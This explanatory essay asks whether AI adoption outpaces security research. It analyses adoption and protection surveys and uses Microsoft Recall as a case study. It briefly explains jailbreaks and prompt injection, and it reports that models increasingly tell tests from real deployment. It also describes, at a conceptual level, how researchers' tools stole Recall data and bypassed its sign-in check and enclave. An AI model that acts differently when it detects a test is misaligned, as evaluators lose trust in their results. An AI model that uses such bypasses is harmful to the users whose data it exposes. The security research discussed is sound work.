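# Does AI adoption outpace security research and risk mitigation?

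## What it would mean for adoption to outpace security

Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, is software that produces text, code, images or actions in response to an instruction, called a prompt. An AI agent is a generative AI system that uses tools, such as a browser or an email account, to act over many steps with little human input. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week by the end of 2025, and the technology had spread faster than the personal computer did.

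A common complaint is that security has not kept up with AI adoption. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a widening gap between adoption and security readiness. The paper draws on consultations with more than 20 experts and may well be right. However, three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge its market. The paper's lead survey also gives figures for only one year, so it cannot show that the gap is widening.

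The complaint that adoption outpaces security raises three questions. Does use outpace security research? How far does pressure from markets and governments slow deployment once a risk appears? And has anyone demonstrated the improvements in trust and safety that developers claim, or do people just assume them? "Adoption" here means use by people and organisations, while "deployment" means putting a system into use. Staff can, for example, adopt a chatbot that their employer never deployed.

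### Security, safety and trust

Security concerns attacks on a system, safety concerns harm done by or through it, and trust concerns what users believe about it. Researchers disagree on how to define the first two. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, separate them by intent: a safe system avoids causing unintended harm, and a secure one withstands deliberate attack. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and adds a checksum, a short number computed from the text, so that he can tell if noise has garbled it. But if Eve alters the message on purpose, she can compute a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic and still be vulnerable to hackers.

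In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguish safety work, which protects the world from the system, from security work, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. They also explain that good results in ordinary use are a poor guide to security, because users might trigger a fault by accident only one time in a million, while an attacker who controls the trigger can set it off every time.

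The definitions conflict over misuse. If someone persuades a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb, that is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards (the refusals, filters and account suspensions that a developer builds in to prevent harmful use). On the definition by intent, this is a security failure, since a person set out to defeat the system, but Bengio and colleagues count malicious misuse under safety. Qi and colleagues report a dispute over whether such cases matter. Critics say that the bomb instructions are too naive to be dangerous, so the jailbreak hardly matters. A security researcher can answer that the safeguard was supposed to hold and did not, and that the same weakness will do more harm once models can give better instructions. Both can be right, because the critics are judging the harm today and the researcher is judging the safeguard.

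Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treat trust as a user's belief that a system will keep to some contract, together with a willingness to be vulnerable if it does not. They want the contract made explicit, because a person may trust a model to summarise a letter but not to pay a bill. They call trust warranted when it results from the system's actual trustworthiness. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) notes that users may fail to trust a trustworthy system and may trust a less trustworthy one. So neither rising use nor growing confidence in surveys can show that a product has become harder to attack.

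### Knowing of a flaw, having a defence, using it

Security research finds, explains or measures the ways AI systems can fail or be compromised by attackers, and develops defences. A mitigation is a measure in use that lowers the chance or severity of a harm. Research may not lead to mitigation, because researchers may know of a flaw that nobody has a defence for, and a good defence may go unused for years.

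Ordinary software has a long record of this. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) traces a flaw in phf, a small program that came with two web servers and let visitors look up names and telephone numbers. Jennifer Myers published the details on 5 February 1996. Over the next few weeks, IBM and two emergency response teams issued advisories explaining how to fix it. In June, someone released a script that automated the attack. Reported break-ins did not climb much until August, six months after the fix, and they continued until November 1998. The counts rely on voluntary reports and miss many intrusions, but missing reports could hardly make the break-ins seem to have lasted longer than they did.

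*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) splits the response to a software flaw into two delays. The patching delay runs from public disclosure to the release of a fix, and the deployment delay runs from that release until the fix is on the affected machines. The study used records from 8.4 million computers to follow 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten popular Windows applications. When attack code came out, the median share of vulnerable machines that already had the fix was at most 14%. Some owners believed they had patched a flaw when another program on the same machine still contained the same faulty code.

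How far this applies to generative AI depends on the product. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, which nearly removes the deployment delay. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer cannot recall such a model and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. Many firms build AI into their own products, and Gekker and colleagues list distribution, integration, organisational capacity and cost as obstacles that can delay a fix or stop these firms from adopting it.

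A patch for phf closed the hole, but AI safeguards often only make an attack harder. Bengio and colleagues judge that eliciting harmful output has become more difficult, though users still sometimes manage it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A developer that announces a defence may therefore have only lowered the odds of a successful attack, and someone has to measure by how much.

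### Does use run ahead of security research?

For a single product, four dates give most of the answer:

- **Wide release:** when the general public, or most of the intended customers, could use the product.
- **Public knowledge of the flaw:** when somebody outside the developer could read about it.
- **First mitigation:** when a measure that lowers the risk was first in use.
- **First independent confirmation:** when someone with no stake in the product showed that the mitigation works.

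The order of events matters as well as the intervals between them. If a product is widely released before anyone describes its flaw, research has lagged behind use, but if researchers had already described the flaw, the developer released the product anyway. For example, an email assistant might obey instructions hidden in a message it reads, an attack called prompt injection. If the developer knew of such attacks before launch, faster discovery would not have protected users, who needed a working defence or a later launch.

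Each date needs a rule for setting it. The date a flaw became public has to stand in for the date it was discovered because, as Arbaugh and colleagues observe, the first person to find a flaw may never tell anyone. They date a flaw from deployment and ignore internal testing, and the date of wide release likewise ignores internal testing. That date is less clear in a staged release, where a limited group gets the model first or everyone gets it with some abilities restricted. The date of confirmation will often be blank because nobody has published confirmation that the mitigation works, which is weaker than evidence that it fails.

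The date of first mitigation also doesn't show how many users were protected. The phf flaw was corrected a few weeks after disclosure, but most of the reported break-ins came after that. The date should therefore be reported with a figure for uptake of the fix wherever one exists. Cases that attract attention because a flaw became public cannot show how common such flaws are across all products. Measuring that requires figures for whole populations of firms or users, which can mislead in another way.

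Here is an example with invented numbers. In the first year 10% of firms use generative AI, and 40% of those adopters check its security before use. A year later 20% of firms use it, and 65% of adopters check.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use generative AI | 10% | 20% |
| Share of adopters that check security | 40% | 65% |
| Adopters that check, as a share of all firms | 4% | 13% |
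| Adopters that do not check, as a share of all firms | 6% | 7% |

The checking rate has improved a great deal, but there are still more unchecked adopters than before. If *a* is the share of firms that adopt and *c* is the share of adopters that check, then unchecked adopters make up *a*(1 − *c*) of all firms. When *a* doubles, 1 − *c* has to halve to keep exposure constant. In this example, the checking rate would have had to reach 70%, but it reached only 65%. A software vendor could truthfully say that practice is getting better, measured as a share of adopters, while a critic could truthfully say that exposure is growing, measured as a share of all firms.

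Neither number measures damage. A firm's check may be a form that nobody reads, and an unchecked agent with access to payments poses a greater risk than an unchecked tool for drafting letters. Growing exposure also doesn't prove that the firms adopted too early, since the benefits may have been worth the risk.

### How far does pressure slow deployment?

Outside pressure delays a product only if the product would have launched sooner without it. Suppose a company plans to launch an assistant in June, outside researchers publish a flaw in May, and the product comes out in September. If the engineers were already running two months late, the criticism accounts for at most one month of the three-month delay. If the company would have found the flaw itself and held the launch for it, the researchers' publicity may not have delayed it any further.

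It is hard to show that criticism of a security flaw delayed a product, because nobody can observe when the product would have launched without the criticism. Gekker and colleagues face the same difficulty when they ask how AI-assisted attack tools affect society, and they recommend counterfactual reasoning and structured comparison. For a delayed product, useful evidence would be a launch date that the company announced before the flaw became public, or internal plans if they surface later. The case is stronger if the product changed during the delay in ways that address the criticism, or if the company launched on time in a country where it didn't face the same pressure. The company's own explanation is worth recording but is weak evidence by itself, because saying it responded to feedback makes the company look better than admitting it was late.

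Slowing can also mean different things. In a pause, work or access stops for a time, which is naturally measured in days. In a narrower release, the product goes ahead with fewer users or fewer abilities, and the measure is who and what the developer left out. In a fall in demand, customers cancel or stay away, though the developer may change nothing, and the evidence is in sales and usage. Confusing these leads to wrong conclusions. For example, a developer could pause training of its next frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) without affecting current adoption, and use of its existing products could grow every week during the pause.

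### Who has confirmed the improvement?

A claimed gain in safety or security can rest on four grades of evidence:

1. **Asserted.** The developer says that the product is safer, or points to a policy.
2. **Measured by the developer.** The company ran tests and published the results, often in a system card, its report on a model's testing and risks.
3. **Reproduced by outsiders.** People independent of the developer ran comparable tests and got comparable results.
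4. **Tested by outsiders with adaptive attacks.** Independent testers knew how the defence works, designed attacks to beat it, and reported how often they succeeded.

An improvement is assumed if it rests only on assertion or the developer's own tests, and demonstrated once outsiders have tested and confirmed it. An assumed improvement may still be real, since a developer usually knows its model better than anyone and may report honestly. But the developer also picks the tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary.

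Policies count as assertions, however detailed they are. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. These public commitments have some value, but someone outside each company needs to check whether it follows its framework and whether doing so prevents harm.

The step from reproduction to adaptive attack matters because an attacker can search for the one-in-a-million fault that a fixed set of tests could miss. If a developer's filter blocks 99 of 100 stored jailbreaks and outsiders get the same result with the same hundred, they have confirmed the developer's result but learned very little about how the filter would handle an attacker who studies it and writes a new jailbreak around it. Red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system with permission, reaches the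 highest grade only if the testers are independent and free to adapt. Results from a red team the developer employs count as the developer's own measurement, even when the attacks are very good.

The grades rank the strength of the evidence about a safeguard, and strong evidence can show that the safeguard works poorly. It may still be worth having. Qi and colleagues argue that measures that fail against attackers can still reduce accidental harm, so evaluators should judge protection against each separately. For example, outsiders might confirm that a filter keeps unwanted content from ordinary users but also find that a determined attacker can get past it.

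Test results can also go out of date, because a developer may change the model or connect it to new tools after testing. The testers' confirmation covers only the version they attacked, with the access it had at the time. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict risk in real use. They add that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment.

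## What the figures show about adoption and protection

Researchers have to survey firms and workers to learn how common AI use is and how many users protect themselves. These surveys leave little doubt that use is rising. They are much less clear about protection, partly because some of the best-known surveys come from companies that sell it.

### How many firms use AI

In September 2023, the US Census Bureau began asking firms whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes at the start and about 10% did by late 2025. The survey goes to 200,000 firms every two weeks, and each firm answers every twelve weeks, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

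In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to cover AI in any business function, and the measured share jumped to about 18%. A bakery that used a chatbot to draft job adverts might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, in which the consultancy Kent Applied reproduces the Bureau's results, shows the share rising from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a consistent range of 17% to 20% for December to May.

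Adoption grew a little under fourfold in three years, which is fast, if we multiply the growth under each wording. Comparing 3.7% directly with 24.6% gives nearly sevenfold, but the wording changed between those two figures.

The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in federal documents. The survey now uses the new name, with a note giving the old one. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise. The share answering yes changed little, going from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0% in the next round.

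Each firm counts equally in these percentages, regardless of size. In Willison's averages for the six rounds to early October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

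Other surveys give very different levels of adoption because their questions and respondents differ. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) reports estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figures with a survey of individuals. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The highest figure comes from a survey of business owners who had taken a Goldman Sachs training programme, reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

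| Who answered | What counted as use | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms with employees (Kent Applied) | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| OECD firms with 10 or more staff (IT-Online) | Any AI | 2025 | 20% |
| OECD firms with 250 or more staff (IT-Online) | Any AI | 2025 | 52% |
| US individuals (Allen) | Generative AI for work | November 2025 | about 41% |
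| US, UK, German and Australian executives (Yotzov and colleagues) | Firm actively uses AI | published February 2026 | 69% |
| Alumni of a Goldman Sachs programme (The Tribune) | Any AI in the business | August 2026 | 86% |

A high adoption figure can include very light use. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and only 15% of the Goldman Sachs alumni had fully integrated it into their core operations. Allen's figure for individuals may also include people using tools that their employers never deployed. Critics or vendors can therefore make the gap between adoption and protection look larger or smaller by choosing between the 86% and 20% figures. The direction of change is clearer, because adoption rose in every survey here that gives figures for more than one year.

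### What adopters report about protection

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) contains the most encouraging result. The share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. In 2026, 40% said they reviewed their tools periodically and 24% said they did so once, which leaves about a third with no process. These percentages don't distinguish thorough assessments from cursory ones.

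ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, governance, security, privacy and emerging technology. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* adds that 39% did not know whether such a process existed. 56% did not know how long it would take to halt a system after a security incident.

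Some of this ignorance may be harmless. A privacy officer might not know how the engineers would disable a customer-service agent, even though the engineers do. But the poll went to the kind of staff who would help handle an incident, and the system would keep running while they found out who could stop it. The 12% is harder to excuse, though those respondents may also be unaware of a test.

The Ponemon Institute conducts a yearly study of data breaches, sponsored by IBM. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). IBM announced that more than 20% of them had a breach targeting AI models or applications. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), which reviews the full report, gives the figure as 21%, up from 13%, which is also the figure IBM (2025) published for the previous edition.

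That 21% is a share of organisations that had already suffered a breach, not of all organisations, and it covers attacks on their own AI. IBM's more widely advertised claim that one in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled instead concerns attackers who used AI against any kind of target. The Forum's finding that 77% of organisations have adopted AI for cybersecurity measures the use of AI for defence and doesn't show whether those organisations secure their AI systems.

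The measures that these organisations published for two successive years moved as follows. ComplexDiscovery is the source for all the IBM figures.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses AI tools before deployment, World Economic Forum | 37% | 64% |
| Has a formal, comprehensive AI policy, ISACA | 28% | 38% |
| Has a finished AI governance policy, IBM's breached firms | 37% | 32% |
| Requires strict approval for AI deployments, IBM's breached firms | 45% | 38% |
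| Red-teams its AI, IBM's breached firms | 22% | 25% |
| Had an incident involving its AI, IBM's breached firms | 13% | 21% |

### Why the surveys point in opposite directions

The Forum's and IBM's surveys appear to conflict on protection. It improved sharply in the Forum's figures, but of the six kinds of control that IBM measured in both years, five became less common and only red-teaming became more common.

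The wording explains some of the difference. An organisation that replaces case-by-case sign-off with a list of tools it has already assessed would count as an improvement in the Forum's figures and could count as a decline in IBM's. But wording can't explain all of it, because ISACA and IBM both asked about a finished AI policy, and ISACA's share rose by ten points while IBM's fell by five.

Another possible explanation is that IBM's study includes only organisations that had a breach. Firms with weak controls are presumably breached more often, so a sample of victims should look worse than the population. This explains a low share of firms with an assessment process, but it has more trouble explaining a fall, as an example with partly invented numbers shows. Suppose the Forum's 37% and 64% held for all firms, and that a firm with no assessment process was twice as likely to suffer a breach.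 The share of breached firms with a process would then rise from 23% in the first year to 47% in the second. For it to stay at 23%, firms without a process would have to go from twice to about six times as likely to be breached, which is a very large change for one year.

The most likely explanation is that IBM's two samples contained different kinds of firm. ComplexDiscovery notes that Ponemon draws a new sample each year, matched on certain characteristics, and picks it by judgement rather than at random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. The answers about AI policy also suggest that the samples differed. Firms with no policy fell from 41% to 35%, firms still writing one rose from 22% to 33%, and firms with a finished one fell from 37% to 32%. If the same firms had answered both times, some must have gone from a finished policy back to a draft. A few may have reopened their policies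 to cover AI agents, but a change in who answered is a simpler explanation.

Ponemon also considers its sample biased towards organisations with mature security programmes, which would make the true state of protection worse than IBM reports. The Forum and ISACA samples have a similar bias, since people who answer cybersecurity surveys probably care about the subject more than most. Their figures are a better guide to trends than IBM's because they didn't select for organisations that had suffered a breach, but all three surveys are likely to miss firms that never think about AI security.

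IBM's data contain one hint that protection works. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls on their AI, meaning rules about who and what can reach a model. Across the whole sample, 40% had access controls on AI models and data. If the two questions meant the same thing, 8% of organisations with an AI-related breach had such controls, compared with nearly half of those without such a breach.

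This large difference is what one would expect if the controls helped, but a company that has just had an incident is also more likely to decide that its controls were inadequate. The causes were often mundane. IBM lists compromised connections to other software and badly configured cloud services as the most common, at 27% each, and finds similar incident rates whether firms used open-source AI or bought it from a vendor.

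### Is the number of unprotected users growing?

According to the Forum's figures, the share of adopters that do not check (1 − *c* in the earlier formula) fell from 63% to 36%. The number of adopters that do not check therefore rose only if total adoption grew to more than 1.75 times (63/36) its earlier level.

Adoption grew by slightly less than that. Allen reports that the share of US firms using AI rose by 68% in the year to September 2025, the last full year under the old Census question. Multiplying 1.68 by 36/63 gives 0.96, so unchecked adopters would have made up almost the same share of all firms at the end of the year as at the beginning.

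This calculation is rough because it combines figures for different populations. The Census Bureau covers US employers of every size, while the Forum surveys organisations around the world and treats an employer with 1,000 staff as small. If checking among ordinary US firms had risen only to 50%, unchecked adopters would have increased by a third. Small firms may lag, since about 74% of the Goldman Sachs alumni who used AI had no formal policy on how employees could use it. Exposure may therefore have grown a good deal or stayed flat, depending on the share of ordinary US firms that check, which the surveys of large organisations don't measure.

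The growth in incidents also needs to be compared with the growth in adoption. Incidents rose from 13% to 21% of breached organisations, an increase of about 60%. If AI use among similar firms grew by about as much, the risk to each adopter did not change, and there were more incidents because there was more AI to attack. But AI use in IBM's sample may have grown more slowly than in the Census figures, in which case the risk per adopter rose. We can't tell from IBM's percentages which happened. More incidents are bad for the people affected either way, but only a higher risk per adopter would show that protection had become weaker.

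The level of protection is easier to judge. Roughly a third of the Forum's organisations assess nothing before deployment, only 38% of ISACA's respondents report a comprehensive policy, and very few report a tested shutdown process. Surveys with different sponsors and methods all show that a large share of adopters lack basic protections, which supports the complaint that many organisations use AI they haven't secured.

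These figures don't support the stronger claim that the gap is widening. ISACA concludes that "AI adoption is accelerating faster than cybersecurity readiness", but the 12% and 56% it relies on cover only one year, and the readiness measure it gives for two years improved. IBM said much the same in 2025, but that was the first year its study covered AI controls, so it had no earlier figure for comparison. Measuring the gap directly would require following a random sample of firms for several years, recording both their AI use and their defences, and testing whether those defences work. All of these surveys rely on what people say about their own employers, so every improvement they report counts as "assumed" under the evidence grades for safety claims.

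### Confidence and experience

AvePoint, which sells data-governance software, commissioned a survey that compares organisations' confidence in their security with the incidents they have experienced. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) gives the sample as 750 enterprise leaders directly responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes. AvePoint (2026) reports that 82.7% were very or extremely confident that they could prevent unauthorised access to data. Yet 72% of the very confident and 62% of the extremely confident had experienced AI-related unauthorised access to data within twelve months.

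AvePoint calls this a paradox, and it does suggest that confidence is poor evidence of safety. A leader who has had an incident in the past year and is still extremely confident may be relying on a later fix, or may just be wrong. But the most confident group had fewer incidents than the next most confident group, so confidence may still be slightly informative. A comparison with leaders who had little confidence would settle this. If 95% of them had incidents, the confident leaders were still not safe, but they were right to feel safer than their peers.

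The high number of reported incidents is a reason for caution. According to AvePoint, 89.5% of organisations had at least one security breach related to generative AI, up from 75.1% a year earlier. IBM's study found AI incidents at 21% of organisations, even though it included only organisations that had suffered a breach. Both figures can be accurate only if they count very different things. If an AI assistant shows an employee a salary file she shouldn't see, that might well count as unauthorised access in one survey and never come to light in the other. AvePoint also has a commercial interest in a broad definition, since more incidents make its product look more necessary.

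The share of leaders in the survey who couldn't say whether employees were using unapproved generative AI tools also rose, from 6.3% to 17.6%. For AI agents, it was 21.1%. Firms may have lost track of what their staff are doing, or leaders who used to answer "no" with confidence may have become more realistic, which would be progress.

### Have security worries slowed adoption?

The surveys give conflicting evidence about delays to AI adoption. AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) claims that data security and data management issues led about 86% of organisations to delay rolling out AI agents and about 87% to delay generative AI. The average delay was nearly six months in each case. If these figures were typical of firms in general, security worries would be one of the main things slowing adoption.

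The Census results don't show adoption being slowed that much. The Bureau asks firms whether they use AI now and whether they expect to within six months. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that around 9% expected to at the start of 2025 and that actual use had reached that level by the end of June. The next winter, expected use within six months was 22%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, and Kent Applied's figures for July 2026 are 21.5% and 21.8%. In both periods, firms adopted AI almost exactly as fast as they had expected to, whatever obstacles they met.

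Both results could still be true. Firms may have allowed for security reviews when they made their predictions. A bank that postpones an agent for six months still counts as a user if its marketing department has a chatbot, so the Census question misses most delays inside firms that already use AI. AvePoint's category is also very broad, because a company with disorganised files has a data management issue even if no one there is worried about attackers. Security concerns probably delay many projects at large organisations without visibly reducing the number of firms that use AI.

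Worries about AI may have more effect on budgets. In May 2026 Ponemon resurveyed the organisations in IBM's study, and 456 replied. Of the roughly 356 that had heard about advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos, 85% planned to spend more on security. In the original study, 64% planned to spend more after their own breach. IBM presents these as a before and after, but ComplexDiscovery points out that the two percentages come from different groups of respondents. Managers who read the news about new models are probably more inclined to spend on security anyway. Both percentages also measure planned rather than actual spending.

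### What the field says it lacks

None of these surveys measures security research, so they can't show whether AI use is outpacing it. A count of papers or grants would come closer, but it would measure effort rather than protection. Many new papers describing attacks, for example, would raise the count without making users safer.

Gekker and colleagues had their experts rank possible projects, once by importance and once by cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems scored highest for importance, followed by better sharing of information about incidents, and then by rules for what AI agents may do and access.

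Only four of the ten most important projects are mainly technical. They are hardware that protects a model and its data while it runs, AI that writes more secure code, tamper-resistant modules for storing a model's parameters, and mathematical proofs that a system cannot take certain dangerous actions. Most of the others need institutions or agreed rules. Examples include audits of AI companies and joint investment by governments and developers in protection that no single company could justify commercially.

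The cost-effectiveness ranking puts even less emphasis on new discoveries. A public collection of trusted tools and guidance ranks first, followed by specifications for high-quality red-teaming and then playbooks for responding to incidents. Much of this work would help people use what researchers already know. If the experts are right, a good part of the shortfall is in mitigation, and more papers alone would not close it.

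These are opinions about where effort would be useful, and a project can rank highly even if many people already work on it. The paper's disclosure lists the red-teaming specifications among the recommendations that could benefit Irregular. RAND, the research institute that employs several of the authors, gave independent reviewers the disclosure and asked them to check whether the method favoured such interests. This review is a useful safeguard, but it can't correct for the choice of whom to consult.

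Of the recommendations, incident sharing bears most directly on the surveys. It ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. If organisations reported AI incidents to a common body under a single definition, researchers could divide incidents by adopters to see whether the risk to each adopter was rising. Currently, they have to choose between survey figures as different as AvePoint's 89.5% and IBM's 21%.

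## Microsoft Recall: a product delayed by outside researchers

Microsoft Recall is a better test than surveys, which can't show whether a security flaw delayed a particular product. Microsoft announced a launch date for Recall before outside researchers published a security flaw in it, and then missed that date by about ten months.

Recall is a feature of Windows 11 that saves a picture of the user's screen every few seconds and makes the pictures searchable. Willison (2024) explains in *My Twitter thread figuring out the AI features in Microsoft's Recall* that text recognition extracts the words from each picture, and a second model converts the image into numbers that represent its content. A search for "blue dress" can therefore find a blue dress even if those words never appeared on screen. Recall was the main AI feature of Copilot+ PCs, Microsoft's new line of computers with a chip for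 running AI models, although it isn't generative AI in the strict sense because it doesn't produce anything new.

### What researchers found before the launch

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 and planned to release it with the new computers on 18 June. According to The Record's *Microsoft reverses course, makes Recall feature opt-in only after security backlash*, Recall was on unless users turned it off. Microsoft said it encrypted the pictures and kept them on the user's device.

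Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who used to work for Microsoft, got Recall running on a computer without the special chip. He reports in *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* that Recall wrote the extracted text to a plain-text database in the user's folder. The encryption helped only if someone stole the laptop, because Windows decrypts files for whoever is logged in.

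Most criminals use infostealers instead of stealing laptops. These malicious programs automatically copy passwords from infected machines. Beaumont tried an off-the-shelf infostealer on his own Recall data. Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to respond, and by then the infostealer had already stolen the data. Several days of activity took up only about 90 kilobytes, so a thief could copy months of it in seconds.

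The database also kept deleted emails and messages set to disappear. Microsoft warned in its FAQ, which Beaumont quotes, that Recall would not hide passwords or account numbers. Microsoft had said that only the user could see the data and had told the BBC that hackers couldn't reach it remotely. Beaumont replied that he could read it from another account on the same computer and had already automated stealing it.

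Other researchers soon backed him up. Alexander Hagenah, an executive at a company that runs stock exchanges in Switzerland and Spain, released a free tool that, according to Brinkmann's *TotalRecall* (2024), could search the entire database. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Bows to Public Pressure, Disables Controversial Windows Recall by Default* reports that James Forshaw of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, also gave evidence of weak protection.

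Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* objects that Hagenah had taken Recall from pre-release builds and removed its security protections. Nobody had tested a finished product, but on 7 June Microsoft announced that it had now encrypted the search database, which it would hardly have needed to do if the researchers had created the problem themselves.

### A ten-month delay

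Most of the dates below come from Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), which the company revised as its plans changed. The date of Beaumont's finding comes from TechRadar's *Windows 11's AI Recall feature is blasted by a security expert*, the date of the testers' preview from Voss (2026), and the date of the general release from GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall* (2026).

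| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 May 2024 | Microsoft announces Recall for release on 18 June |
| 30 May 2024 | Beaumont posts that he has automated theft of the database |
| 5 June 2024 | Brinkmann reports on Hagenah's tool |
| 7 June 2024 | Microsoft makes Recall opt-in but keeps the launch date |
| 13 June 2024 | Microsoft withdraws Recall from the launch |
| 31 October 2024 | Microsoft announces a further delay |
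| November 2024 | Testers in the Windows Insider Program get a redesigned preview |
| April 2025 | Microsoft releases Recall to owners of Copilot+ PCs |

Microsoft published a blog post about Recall on 25 April 2025. If we take that as the release date, the delay was 311 days. Windows Central's *Why this Windows Recall feature raises real security questions* puts the delay at over a year, but Microsoft first announced Recall only eleven months before the post.

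The evidence that criticism caused the delay is unusually good. Microsoft had set the release date before researchers published their findings, and it used the extra time to change what they had criticised.

The researchers' findings may not explain the full ten-month delay. Directions on Microsoft (2024), an analyst firm, writes that Recall had received little or no external testing because Microsoft wanted the launch to be a surprise. Some of the delay therefore went to ordinary testing that the company had skipped. The findings started the delay, but its length probably depended more on the amount of engineering work.

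### What Microsoft changed, and who tested it

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the redesign. The company said its own attack team had spent months on reviews and penetration tests, and that an outside vendor had also tested the design. Engadget's *Microsoft explains how it's tackling security and privacy for Recall* points out that Microsoft didn't name the vendor. Microsoft also gave no results from either team's work, so at that stage the improvements were only claims.

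In April 2025, according to Pixel Envy's *Microsoft Is Bringing Recall Back to Windows*, Beaumont complained that nobody had published any research on Recall in almost a year and that news articles were repeating Microsoft's claims. The most detailed outside test came from Hagenah, who sent his results to Microsoft in March 2026, about eleven months after the general release.

The simplest change was to leave Recall off unless the user turns it on. Anyone setting up a new computer can check this. Outsiders have confirmed the change, including Beaumont, who found the set-up process improved in the April 2025 preview. To get around this default, an attacker would need malware that turns Recall on without the user noticing. Microsoft says it guards against this by requiring a sign-in check to change the settings.

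The same Windows Hello sign-in check, a face or fingerprint scan, now protects the saved pictures. Access expires after a while, which Microsoft said would restrict malware that tries to "ride along" when the user signs in. Hagenah built a new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, that rides along in this way. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that the tool becomes active once the user has signed in and can then extract Recall's full contents without administrator rights.

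An independent tester has subjected the sign-in check to an adaptive attack, the highest grade of evidence, and the check failed against malware already running in the user's account. According to daily.dev's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction*, Beaumont confirmed the finding, and the extraction set off no antivirus alert. Hagenah could also extract screenshots and read some metadata without any Windows Hello check, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that snapshots are available only after that check.

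A more ordinary weakness is that Recall accepts a PIN once the user has set it up, in case the scanner breaks. A controlling partner who knows the PIN could presumably look through months of someone's activity. Beaumont reported in 2024 that privacy specialists were extremely worried about domestic abuse.

Microsoft also encrypted each picture with a separate key and tied the keys to the computer's security chip, so a copied file should be useless on another machine. Hagenah calls the encryption sound, and his choice of a different method of attack suggests that simply copying the database no longer works. But he didn't test the encryption itself, so this improvement has not quite been demonstrated.

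Recall now decrypts and searches the pictures inside an enclave, a part of memory that even an administrator's programs can't read. Hagenah calls the enclave "rock solid", but he again bypassed it. The program that displays the pictures runs outside the enclave, and Windows doesn't stop other software in the same user's account from inserting code into that program. Hagenah's tool collects the decrypted pictures there.

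Microsoft closed his report on 3 April 2026, four weeks after he submitted it, and replied that the behaviour was within Recall's documented design. The company had stated in 2024 that the display program ran outside the enclave and was treated as untrusted. Thurrott agrees with Microsoft, because a program can generally access whatever the signed-in user running it can. PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* suggests that a full fix would probably require rebuilding the foundations of Windows.

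Microsoft is right that the attack doesn't cross any boundary the company had promised to defend, but a reader of the 2024 post could reasonably have expected more protection from malware that waits for the user to sign in. The redesign does make theft harder. An attacker can no longer take the whole database at any moment and generally has to be on the machine when the owner opens Recall, so people who rarely open it are much better protected than people who use it every day.

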